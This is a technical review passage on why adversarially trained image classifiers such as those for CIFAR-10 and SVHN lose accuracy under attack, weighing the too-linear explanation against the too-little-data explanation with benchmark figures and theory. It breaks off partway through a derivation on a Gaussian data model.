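# The gap between clean and robust accuracy in adversarially trained image classifiers: too little data or too much linearity

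## What the accuracy gap is and how large it is now

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a neural network mislabel them. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice, and ordinary training gives almost no protection against them. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on cleaning attacked images before classification, includes an ordinarily trained network that correctly labels 97.02% of unmodified test photographs, but none once an attacker may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range. Adversarially trained networks do far better under attack, and the best now label about three quarters of attacked images correctly. They still mislabel the rest, and they make more errors on unmodified images than ordinarily trained networks do. Some researchers attribute this to a shortage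 of training examples, others to networks that respond too linearly to their inputs.

### How adversarial training works

A network receives a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to that list. Most studies impose an ℓ∞ limit, which allows the attacker to change all 3,072 numbers, each by at most the perturbation limit ε. The usual ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of colour values.

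Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training objective as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from that label. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer then chooses weights that minimize this worst-case loss, which is the outer minimum. In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions.

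Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

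$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any value beyond the limit back to the limit. Repeating the step makes the attack much stronger. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) attacked an ordinarily trained classifier of house numbers at ε = 8/255. The classifier's accuracy was 64.4% under FGSM, 26.0% under five steps of PGD, 5.47% under ten and 1.96% under twenty.

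Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that other attacks using only gradients will seldom find much stronger perturbations than PGD does, though the authors concede that isolated points with higher loss could exist. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training iteration with the usual ten-step PGD attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

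Several of the strongest recent networks use a modified loss, TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The right-hand term measures how far the network's output probabilities f move when an attacker perturbs the image, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) set it to 5 for photographs and 6 for house numbers. The clean and robust accuracies of a TRADES network therefore depend partly on the choice of β.

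### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and it is easy to measure. Robust accuracy is harder to measure, because an attack that fails on an image does not prove that no perturbation would succeed. Every published figure for robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a weak attack makes that figure too high.

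Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy more reliably in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the nearest misclassified point, and one that uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. When Croce and Hein re-tested published CIFAR-10 defences, one fell from a claimed 66.9% to 26.93% and another from 60.6% to 36.64%. Others held up better, including the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019), which fell from 62.5% to 59.53%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

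A robust accuracy figure also applies to only one kind of perturbation limit. *ADBM* re-tested a network that Wang and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and measured 70.72% robust accuracy within the usual ℓ∞ limit. The same network scored 28.98% under an ℓ2 limit of 1, which caps the perturbation's overall Euclidean size instead of the largest single change.

### CIFAR-10 and SVHN

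CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000. Although the dataset is old, it is still central to the field because it is small and adversarial training takes a lot of computation. The largest RobustBench ranking uses it.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images of the same size, each showing a digit from a house number. It also has a separate "extra" set, so researchers can study the effect of more data by adding real images of the same kind. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) added 80,000 images drawn at random from the extra set, which more than doubled the training data.

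Carmon and colleagues found that their training configuration gave weak and inconsistent results on SVHN at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so they used 4/255 instead. Their robust accuracies on SVHN therefore cannot be compared directly with those from papers that kept the larger limit.

### Three different gaps

The clean-robust gap is a network's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy. The clean accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network minus that of an adversarially trained one. The robust generalization gap is a network's robust accuracy on its training images minus its robust accuracy on test images.

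The best CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues is a WideResNet-70-16, a common design with 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width. Its clean accuracy is 93.25% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 70.69%, so its clean-robust gap is 22.56 points. The ordinarily trained network in *ADBM* has the same architecture and a clean accuracy of 97.02%, so the drop in clean accuracy with adversarial training is 3.77 points. The table compares these figures with those for an early CIFAR-10 network and a recent SVHN one, all in percentages or percentage points.

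| Network | Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust | Clean-robust gap | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.3 | 45.8 (PGD) | 41.5 | 7.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 97.02 | 93.25 | 70.69 (AutoAttack) | 22.56 | 3.77 |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | SVHN | 98.11 | 95.56 | 64.01 (AutoAttack) | 31.55 | 2.55 |

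Between 2017 and 2023, the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training and the clean-robust gap both roughly halved on CIFAR-10. The gap probably fell by more than that, because Mądry and colleagues used a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The SVHN network loses less clean accuracy than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but its clean-robust gap is nine points wider. Subtracting the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from the standard network's isolates the effect of adversarial training only if both had the same training data, and Wang and colleagues added 50 million synthetic images to theirs.

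The robust generalization gap calls for a measurement that leaderboards leave out, robust accuracy on the training images. It can grow during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls markedly as training continues. Simple arithmetic links this quantity to the clean-robust gap on test images:

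clean-robust gap = (clean test accuracy − robust training accuracy) + robust generalization gap

Suppose a network scores 85% on clean test images and 50% on attacked ones. If its robust accuracy on the training images is 90%, it has learned to resist attacks on those images but doesn't generalize well to new ones. A robust training accuracy of only 55% would mean that it failed to learn to resist many of the attacks even on the training images, so the low test score would need an explanation other than poor generalization. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case of this second failure when small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to a single class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

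### The current size of the gap

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares every adversarially trained network in four RobustBench rankings with ordinarily trained ones. The 98 networks from the CIFAR-10 ranking at ε = 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, an average gap of 34.05 points. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with matched architectures, and 12.01 points lower than that of the best ordinarily trained network on record, which reaches 99.50%.

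The 12.01-point figure mixes the effect of adversarial training with the advantage of a better architecture, so 7.59 points is closer to the accuracy loss defined above. However, the 7.59 figure relies partly on accuracies borrowed from similar architectures. Bunzel found a match for 96 of the 98 networks, but only 41 had a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same architecture. The mean loss for those 41 is 7.92 points. For the WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel used the 95.34% of a smaller related network, whereas *ADBM* reports 97.02% for the WideResNet-70-16 itself. The substitute would put the loss for the network of Wang and colleagues at 2.09 points instead of 3.77, so the matched comparison may well understate the loss for the largest networks.

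These averages also combine work from 2018 to 2024, and mean clean accuracy among the CIFAR-10 networks rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those published in 2024. The most robust network in the ranking, which Amini and colleagues produced in 2024 by modifying a network after its training, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, a gap of about 18.3 points. Its clean accuracy is 5.90 points below that of the best ordinary network. Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for its architecture, a WideResNet-94-16, but the slightly smaller WideResNet-70-16 reaches 97.02% with ordinary training, which would put the loss in clean accuracy at about 3.4 points. The network still misclassifies about 25% of attacked images, and some of these errors may be unavoidable, since Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling on robust accuracy near 90%.

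CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 categories, leaving a tenth as many per category. Its 38 networks average 66.61% clean and 32.12% robust accuracy. The gap of 34.49 points is almost the same as on CIFAR-10, but the loss of clean accuracy relative to a matched architecture more than doubles, to 17.47 points. Robust accuracy is also a smaller share of clean accuracy, at 48% compared with 61% on CIFAR-10. Having fewer images per category may be the reason, but distinguishing 100 categories is also a harder task, and the averages cannot separate the two effects.

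Bunzel's newest networks date from 2024, and later claims come from individual papers. The highest robust accuracy claimed is in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a single-author preprint by Kai Wang (2026). Wang took the leading network of Bartoldson and colleagues and replaced its last layer with one that compares an image's features with the average features of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The gap shrank by 4.1 points, but 1.8 of those points came from the fall in clean accuracy.

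The 76.4% does not yet count as a record. Kai Wang tested on a quarter of the test images with 40 attack steps instead of 100, and estimates that such shortcuts raise the scores by about half a point. The new layer also makes gradients unreliable, so Wang relies on a custom attack. The re-tests by Croce and Hein are a reason to wait for an independent check.

The gap can also widen when clean and robust accuracy both improve. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the internal representations of an image-generating model as an extra training signal, and reports better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 68.34% to 69.85% and robust accuracy from 35.72% to 36.27%, so the gap grew by about one percentage point.

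Most of the high scores come from very large networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training. That is about 25 points below the top of the ranking.

The rankings that Bunzel used do not include SVHN, so its best result is harder to establish. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported a strong result of 64.01% robust and 95.56% clean accuracy, which later work may have surpassed. *ADBM* re-tested the same method and measured 64.00% robust accuracy. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the best SVHN network without synthetic data had 92.87% clean and 56.83% robust accuracy.

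### The two explanations

According to the data explanation, robust accuracy has a higher sample complexity than clean accuracy, meaning that a network needs more training examples to reach the same level. CIFAR-10 and SVHN would then have enough images to teach a network to classify ordinary images well, but too few to teach it to classify attacked ones well. This would directly explain the robust generalization gap and, through it, the clean-robust gap on test images. It would explain the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training only if more data also restored that accuracy.

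According to the linearity explanation, a network's output changes almost in proportion to its input, so thousands of tiny changes to colour values, each pushing in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. Training on more images of the same kind would not change this, and fixing it would require a different network or a different training method. The explanation addresses the clean-robust gap and predicts such a gap on training images as well as test images. It implies nothing definite about the robust generalization gap, and it is relevant to the accuracy cost only if making a network less sensitive to small changes also makes it worse at telling categories apart.

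## The argument that networks are too linear

The linearity explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that networks were too nonlinear, when they described adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. The 2014 claim concerned ordinarily trained networks, and applying it to adversarially trained ones is a further step.

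### The earlier view

The 2013 paper offered little more than an analogy with the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) quotes the analogy and explains it. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adversarial examples might occupy pockets of image space that are too small for a test set to be likely to contain one, but spread densely enough that every test image has one nearby.

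Tanay and Griffin give an example of such a classifier. It has to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. It makes no mistakes on randomly drawn numbers, but an attacker can fool it with an arbitrarily small change. The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange function. Szegedy and colleagues suggested only that the high nonlinearity of deep networks made such functions possible.

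Two facts fit this explanation poorly. Linear classifiers are also vulnerable, even though their flat decision boundaries cannot form pockets. And an image that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training images, which would be odd if each network had its own scattered pockets.

### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score w·x. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no input may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

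$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

With n inputs and weights of average size m, the change in the score is εmn. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input, ε, stays the same.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs. Suppose all the weights have size m and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each input then contributes 0.031m to the change in the output, and if the attacker matches the signs of the changes to the signs of the weights, the contributions add up to about 96m. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is √3,072 × 0.031m, or about 1.7m. The attacker's changes therefore have about 55 times the effect of random changes of the same size. This explains why image classifiers tolerate random noise well but hardly tolerate noise aligned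 with the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers had deliberately made deep networks close to linear. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Older sigmoid units are curved, but practitioners tune them to stay mostly in the straight part, because gradients are more useful there.

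If a network is close to linear, an attacker can treat its loss as a linear function and apply the same formula, with the gradient in place of the weights. The result is FGSM, the one-step attack from the previous section. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation exactly. For a deep network, it relies on the loss staying roughly linear from the original image to the perturbation limit, so it served as a test of the theory as well as a fast attack.

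### The experiments of 2014

Most of the tests used MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They defended this choice by arguing that people can still read the altered digits, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 0.1, but they applied it to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it does not convert directly to the 0–255 scale.

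| Model | Dataset | Error under FGSM (%) | Average confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, a linear classifier | MNIST | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 87.15 | 96.6 |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 55.4 | 1.2 |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | MNIST | 17.9 | 81.4 |

A single step along the sign of the gradient caused the ordinarily trained networks to misclassify almost nine images in ten. This supports the theory but does not settle it, since one step can also succeed on a curved function if it keeps rising for long enough. More direct evidence came from gradually perturbing an image of a digit along the FGSM direction and recording the network's output for each class. The outputs followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial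 examples lay in small, isolated pockets, the labels would have flickered between right and wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues next examined why different models make the same mistakes. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, so changing an image in a direction that harms one network's accuracy also harms the others'. They took images that fooled a deep maxout network and tested two simpler models on them. When softmax regression also misclassified an image, it gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear, gave the same wrong digit for 54.3% of the images it got wrong.

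The difference is in the predicted direction, but 54.3% is still far above the roughly 11% expected from choosing at random among the nine wrong digits. The paper attributes this agreement to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. It could equally mean that the perturbations contain faint traces of another digit, which any competent classifier would pick up, linear or not. The paper concedes that its hypothesis does not explain every shared error.

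"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports tests of two rival explanations. One was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging several networks should remove, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of images designed to fool the whole ensemble. The other was that networks are vulnerable because they learn only to label digits, but a model also trained to represent what digits look like misclassified 97.5% of adversarial images.

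### Ease of training against resistance

The RBF network in the table shows what less linear behaviour can achieve. Each unit compares the image x with a stored centre μ:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\big((x-\mu)^{\top}\beta\,(x-\mu)\big)$$

The matrix β makes the exponent more negative as x moves away from μ, so the unit responds strongly only to images close to its centre, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing as an image moves in the direction of its weights. Under attack, the RBF network classified only 44.6% of images correctly, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The usual measure of robust accuracy ignores confidence, so it would not reflect that a user could have detected the failures and rejected the answers.

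RBF units are poor at recognizing an object that has moved or changed shape, so a shallow network of them generalizes badly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the units' low confidence on unfamiliar inputs with the power of deep networks by building models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attacks had a high error rate on its training images.

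From this they inferred a tension between ease of training and resistance to attack. Gradient descent works best when changing the weights has a steady, predictable effect on the output, but the same steadiness lets an attacker predict the effect of changing the image. They hoped that better optimization methods would one day train more nonlinear networks. But the evidence for the tension is thin. They reported no error rates for the quadratic models, and the failure with the training methods of 2014 could be due to either nonlinearity itself or those methods.

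### What adversarial training corrected

The same paper introduced a practical form of adversarial training. Half of the loss came from the original images and half from FGSM versions of them, recomputed as the network changed. The maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%.

Error on unmodified digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.782% with a larger network. Adversarial training therefore did not reduce clean accuracy on MNIST the way it does on CIFAR-10. The 17.9% error rate is for one-step attacks only, and an attack with many steps could have raised it considerably.

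Random noise was no substitute for adversarial examples in training. Under FGSM, a network trained with each pixel shifted randomly up or down by ε had an error rate of 86.2%, and one trained with shifts drawn uniformly from the permitted range had an error rate of 90.4%. Both were about the same as for an undefended network. The dot-product calculation predicts this, because random changes mostly cancel, so training rarely includes a harmful perturbation.

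Linear classifiers and deep networks should benefit from adversarial training to very different degrees. For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and bias b, the worst-case version of the logistic loss has a simple form:

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\big)\Big)$$

Training can lower this loss only by shrinking the weights overall or by choosing weights that separate the classes more widely. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with a hidden layer can be flat around each training image and still give different images different labels. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network of this kind can represent such a function, but not that training will find it.

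Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as partly correcting an excessively linear response. They add that one might also conclude that the model families in use are intrinsically flawed. They did not measure how linear the network remained after adversarial training, and their tests do not establish that excessive linearity caused its remaining errors.

### The boundary-tilting objection

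Tanay and Griffin disputed the central step of the argument. The perturbation changes the score w·x by an amount that grows with the number of inputs, but the score itself also grows, as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The important quantity is the ratio between the two, which stays constant.

They checked this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. One classifier used the original 28 × 28 pixel digits, and the other used digits enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation, with a little noise added. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the attacker needed a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both come to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many inputs gave the attacker practically no advantage.

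However, enlarging an image adds no independent information about the digit. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an artificial task in which every additional input is a new, weak clue, though it does not discuss this objection. The label is +1 or −1, and each of n inputs independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can add up the inputs and take the sign of the total. With 10,000 inputs, the total averages 200 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who may move each input by 0.5 can shift the total by 5,000, which is almost always enough to reverse its sign.

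In Nakkiran's task, too, the ratio of the attacker's shift to the average score is the same for any number of inputs n, consistent with Tanay and Griffin's objection. But a large n allows a classifier to become accurate by relying entirely on clues that are each much weaker than ε. Their objection therefore refutes the claim that high dimension is enough to create adversarial examples, but not a narrower claim about classifiers that sum many weak clues.

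Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with high-dimensional input and no adversarial examples. In their toy images of 100 × 100 pixels, the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would also leave a person unsure of the class. This means changing each pixel in that half by about 0.5, sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255.

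Finally, they object that a theory based on linear classifiers does not explain why a deep network on photographs is so much easier to fool than a linear classifier on MNIST digits. The perturbations that fool the linear classifiers are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool the deep network are invisible and look like noise.

They propose instead that natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible images. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes inside this region, but outside it the boundary can lean at almost any angle. If it leans far enough, it passes very close to the images while still separating the classes correctly. An attacker can then move an image out of the region and across the boundary with a small change in a direction in which real images hardly vary.

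Tanay and Griffin calculate that such a tilt can have little effect on clean accuracy. In their example, the images have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but it reduces the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. The boundary can be flat in both cases, so linear classifiers can have this problem, but linearity does not cause it.

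In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong tilting appeared when the regularization was too weak and the classifier overfitted its training data, which brings their account closer to the data explanation. More images would not necessarily remove the tilt, because a direction in which natural images never vary remains unconstrained however many the trainer collects. Adversarial training supplies variation in such directions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that this training removes the tilt, which would explain why perturbations against adversarially trained networks look more like parts of real images.

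*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a survey by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), lists several explanations for adversarial images and concludes that none is fully accepted.

### Classifiers from too simple a family

Later theorists kept the suspicion that something about the networks was too simple, and replaced the informal word "linear" with statements about whole families of classifiers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined robustness as the average Euclidean distance from an image to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. For a linear classifier f without a bias term and two equally common classes, they proved that

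$$\rho_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mathbb{E}_{1}[x] - \mathbb{E}_{-1}[x]\|_2 + 2M\,R(f)$$

Here ρ_adv is the robustness, the two expectations are the average images of the classes, M is the greatest length of any image, and R is the error rate. If the average images are close together, every accurate linear classifier is easy to fool, however it was trained. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier can tolerate more random noise than adversarial noise, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of input dimensions. The factor of 55 in the CIFAR-10 calculation above is an example of this scaling.

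For quadratic classifiers, which also use products of pairs of pixels, the corresponding limit depends on how much the classes differ in those products. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by measuring total brightness, so an imperceptible change can fool it. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, so an attacker has to alter the line itself. On this account, a classifier is fragile if it is not flexible enough for the task.

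The experiments support this for digits but much less for photographs. In telling 4s from 5s, a linear classifier had a robustness of 0.08, while the most flexible classifier had 0.32 and was also more accurate. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72. For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, that distance was 0.39, and all five classifiers had a robustness between 0.03 and 0.06. The quadratic classifier scored 0.03, slightly below the linear classifier's 0.04.

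The theorem does not explain the poor result on photographs. The images had length 1, and the linear classifier's training error was 14.5%, so the error term alone adds 0.29 to the limit, bringing it to about 0.35, far above the measured 0.04. For the quadratic classifier, the theoretical limit exceeds the distance between the classes, so it is uninformative. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that a better training method might help as much as a more flexible family of classifiers. In small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a second layer improved robustness significantly, a third added little, and wider layers had almost no effect. None of these classifiers was adversarially trained.

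In Nakkiran's task with weak clues, every linear classifier has a substantial error rate under attack. A simple nonlinear classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 is almost never wrong, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. A similar thresholding step matters in proofs about how many examples robust learning needs.

The same task produces an accuracy cost. Consider linear classifiers that add up some of the inputs and ignore the rest. Including more inputs makes such a classifier more accurate on clean data and also gives the attacker more to work with. Nakkiran proves that for some constant γ that does not depend on the number of inputs,

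$$\text{error under attack} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

A classifier in this family with very low clean error must therefore fail on nearly every attacked input. Allowing rounding removes the trade-off, so it comes from the restricted family and not from the task.

A simple preprocessing step like rounding is not always enough to make a classifier robust. Nakkiran shows this with a task in which one input contains the label in a faint form and the other inputs encode it through a function that is extremely hard to compute. Reading the faint input gives perfect clean accuracy. But an attacker can erase that input, so a robust classifier has to compute the hard function, which takes exponentially long. Nakkiran admits that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. The construction proves that robust classification can be far more complex than ordinary classification, but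 it doesn't show whether this is true for photographs.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, went further by analysing the training of a two-layer ReLU network. Each artificial input is a vector of d numbers, made by adding noise to a sum of about k elements from a dictionary of d elements, where k is much smaller than d. The label depends on which elements are present and with what sign. A linear classifier has to respond to all d elements, so an attacker can add a small amount of each. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of order 1/√d is enough to change its prediction.

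A more robust classifier ignores any element whose signal is below a threshold, so the traces have no effect and the attacker needs a perturbation of order 1/√k. ReLU units can implement the threshold, because a unit with a negative bias outputs zero until its signal is strong enough. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers and polynomials of fixed degree cannot be this robust. Under small ℓ∞ perturbations that an adversarially trained network withstands, these classifiers have an error rate of about 50% or worse, which is no better than guessing.

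Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives their network nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even though the network is rich enough to be robust. Each unit learns mainly one dictionary element, but gradient descent also adds a small mixture of all the others, because that mixture correlates slightly with the label. Clean inputs barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training never removes it, even with unlimited clean examples, but an attacker can activate it easily. Because the mixture does not depend on the network's random starting weights, the same perturbation also fools other networks trained on the task. This explains the shared errors without assuming that the networks resemble a linear classifier.

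Adversarial training removes the mixtures while changing the weights only slightly, and the resulting network is provably robust to almost every attack within the limit. Real networks show some of the same pattern. When a ResNet-34 was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy rose from zero to above 42%, and most units kept weights close to those from ordinary training. Clean accuracy was above 80% before adversarial training and above 65% after it. The theorem explains why adversarial training helps, but it predicts nearly perfect clean and robust accuracy afterward, so it doesn't explain why so large a gap remains.

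### Three meanings of "too linear"

These arguments use "linear" in senses that do not imply one another. A network may be linear within the perturbation limit, so that its gradient at an image accurately predicts the loss anywhere the attacker can reach. FGSM would then be close to the strongest possible attack. The ordinarily trained house-number classifier in the previous section is not linear in this sense, since twenty steps of PGD fooled it far more often than FGSM did. Linearity within the limit also does not by itself make a network vulnerable. A linear function with a small slope changes little under attack, and a network fails only if ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components is large compared with its margin.

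A network may also be linear far from its training data, where its outputs keep growing and it becomes confident in its predictions. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it gave some class a probability above one half for 93.4% of the noise images. An RBF network trained on digits never did so on the same kind of noise. Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure this behaviour, because the attacker has to stay close to a real photograph. Fixing it also may not help against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network until it rejected all the random noise, but a single FGSM step applied to the noise could still fool it.

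Finally, a network may be too linear in the sense that it belongs to too simple a family of functions. Fawzi and colleagues, Nakkiran, and Allen-Zhu and Li made this sense precise. A ReLU network can belong to a richer family and still be linear around most images, since it consists of linear pieces, which later researchers have counted. Allen-Zhu and Li's robust network is itself built from ReLUs, which Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for excessive linearity, and it is robust because of where its flat pieces lie.

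Nakkiran comes closest to extending the argument to adversarially trained networks, suggesting that methods designed to produce robust classifiers may fall short because researchers are searching too limited a family of classifiers, however many examples they have. Nakkiran cites the finding of Mądry and colleagues that larger networks resist attacks better, up to a point. But Nakkiran presents this only as a possible explanation, proves it for artificial tasks without testing it on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and allows that a shortage of examples may also contribute. The proven limits apply to families much simpler than the deep networks in use, so the extension still needs evidence from adversarially trained networks.

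## Proofs that robust learning needs more examples

For some kinds of data, learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the learning algorithm. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a simple artificial dataset. Unlike the limits in the previous section, this result holds for every family of classifiers, including deep networks. It became the main theoretical support for the data explanation.

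On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained wide ResNet fit its training images fully even under attack, but its robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images, at 47%. This robust generalization gap was larger than the 40-point gap between the network's clean test accuracy, 87%, and its robust test accuracy. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and differed little between training and test digits. These results led Schmidt and colleagues to ask how many examples robust generalization takes, and they chose data simple enough to allow an exact answer.

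### The Gaussian model

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d inputs. The average of the positive class is an unknown vector θ, and the average of the negative class is −θ. Every input also carries independent normal noise with standard deviation σ:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The attacker may change each input by at most ε. The learner sees n labelled examples and can estimate θ by averaging them, after reversing the sign of the negative ones:

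$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(w\cdot x)$$

With a single example, w is mostly noise, yet the classifier can still be accurate. Suppose the training example has noise g and a new example has noise g′. Multiplying the new example's score by its label gives

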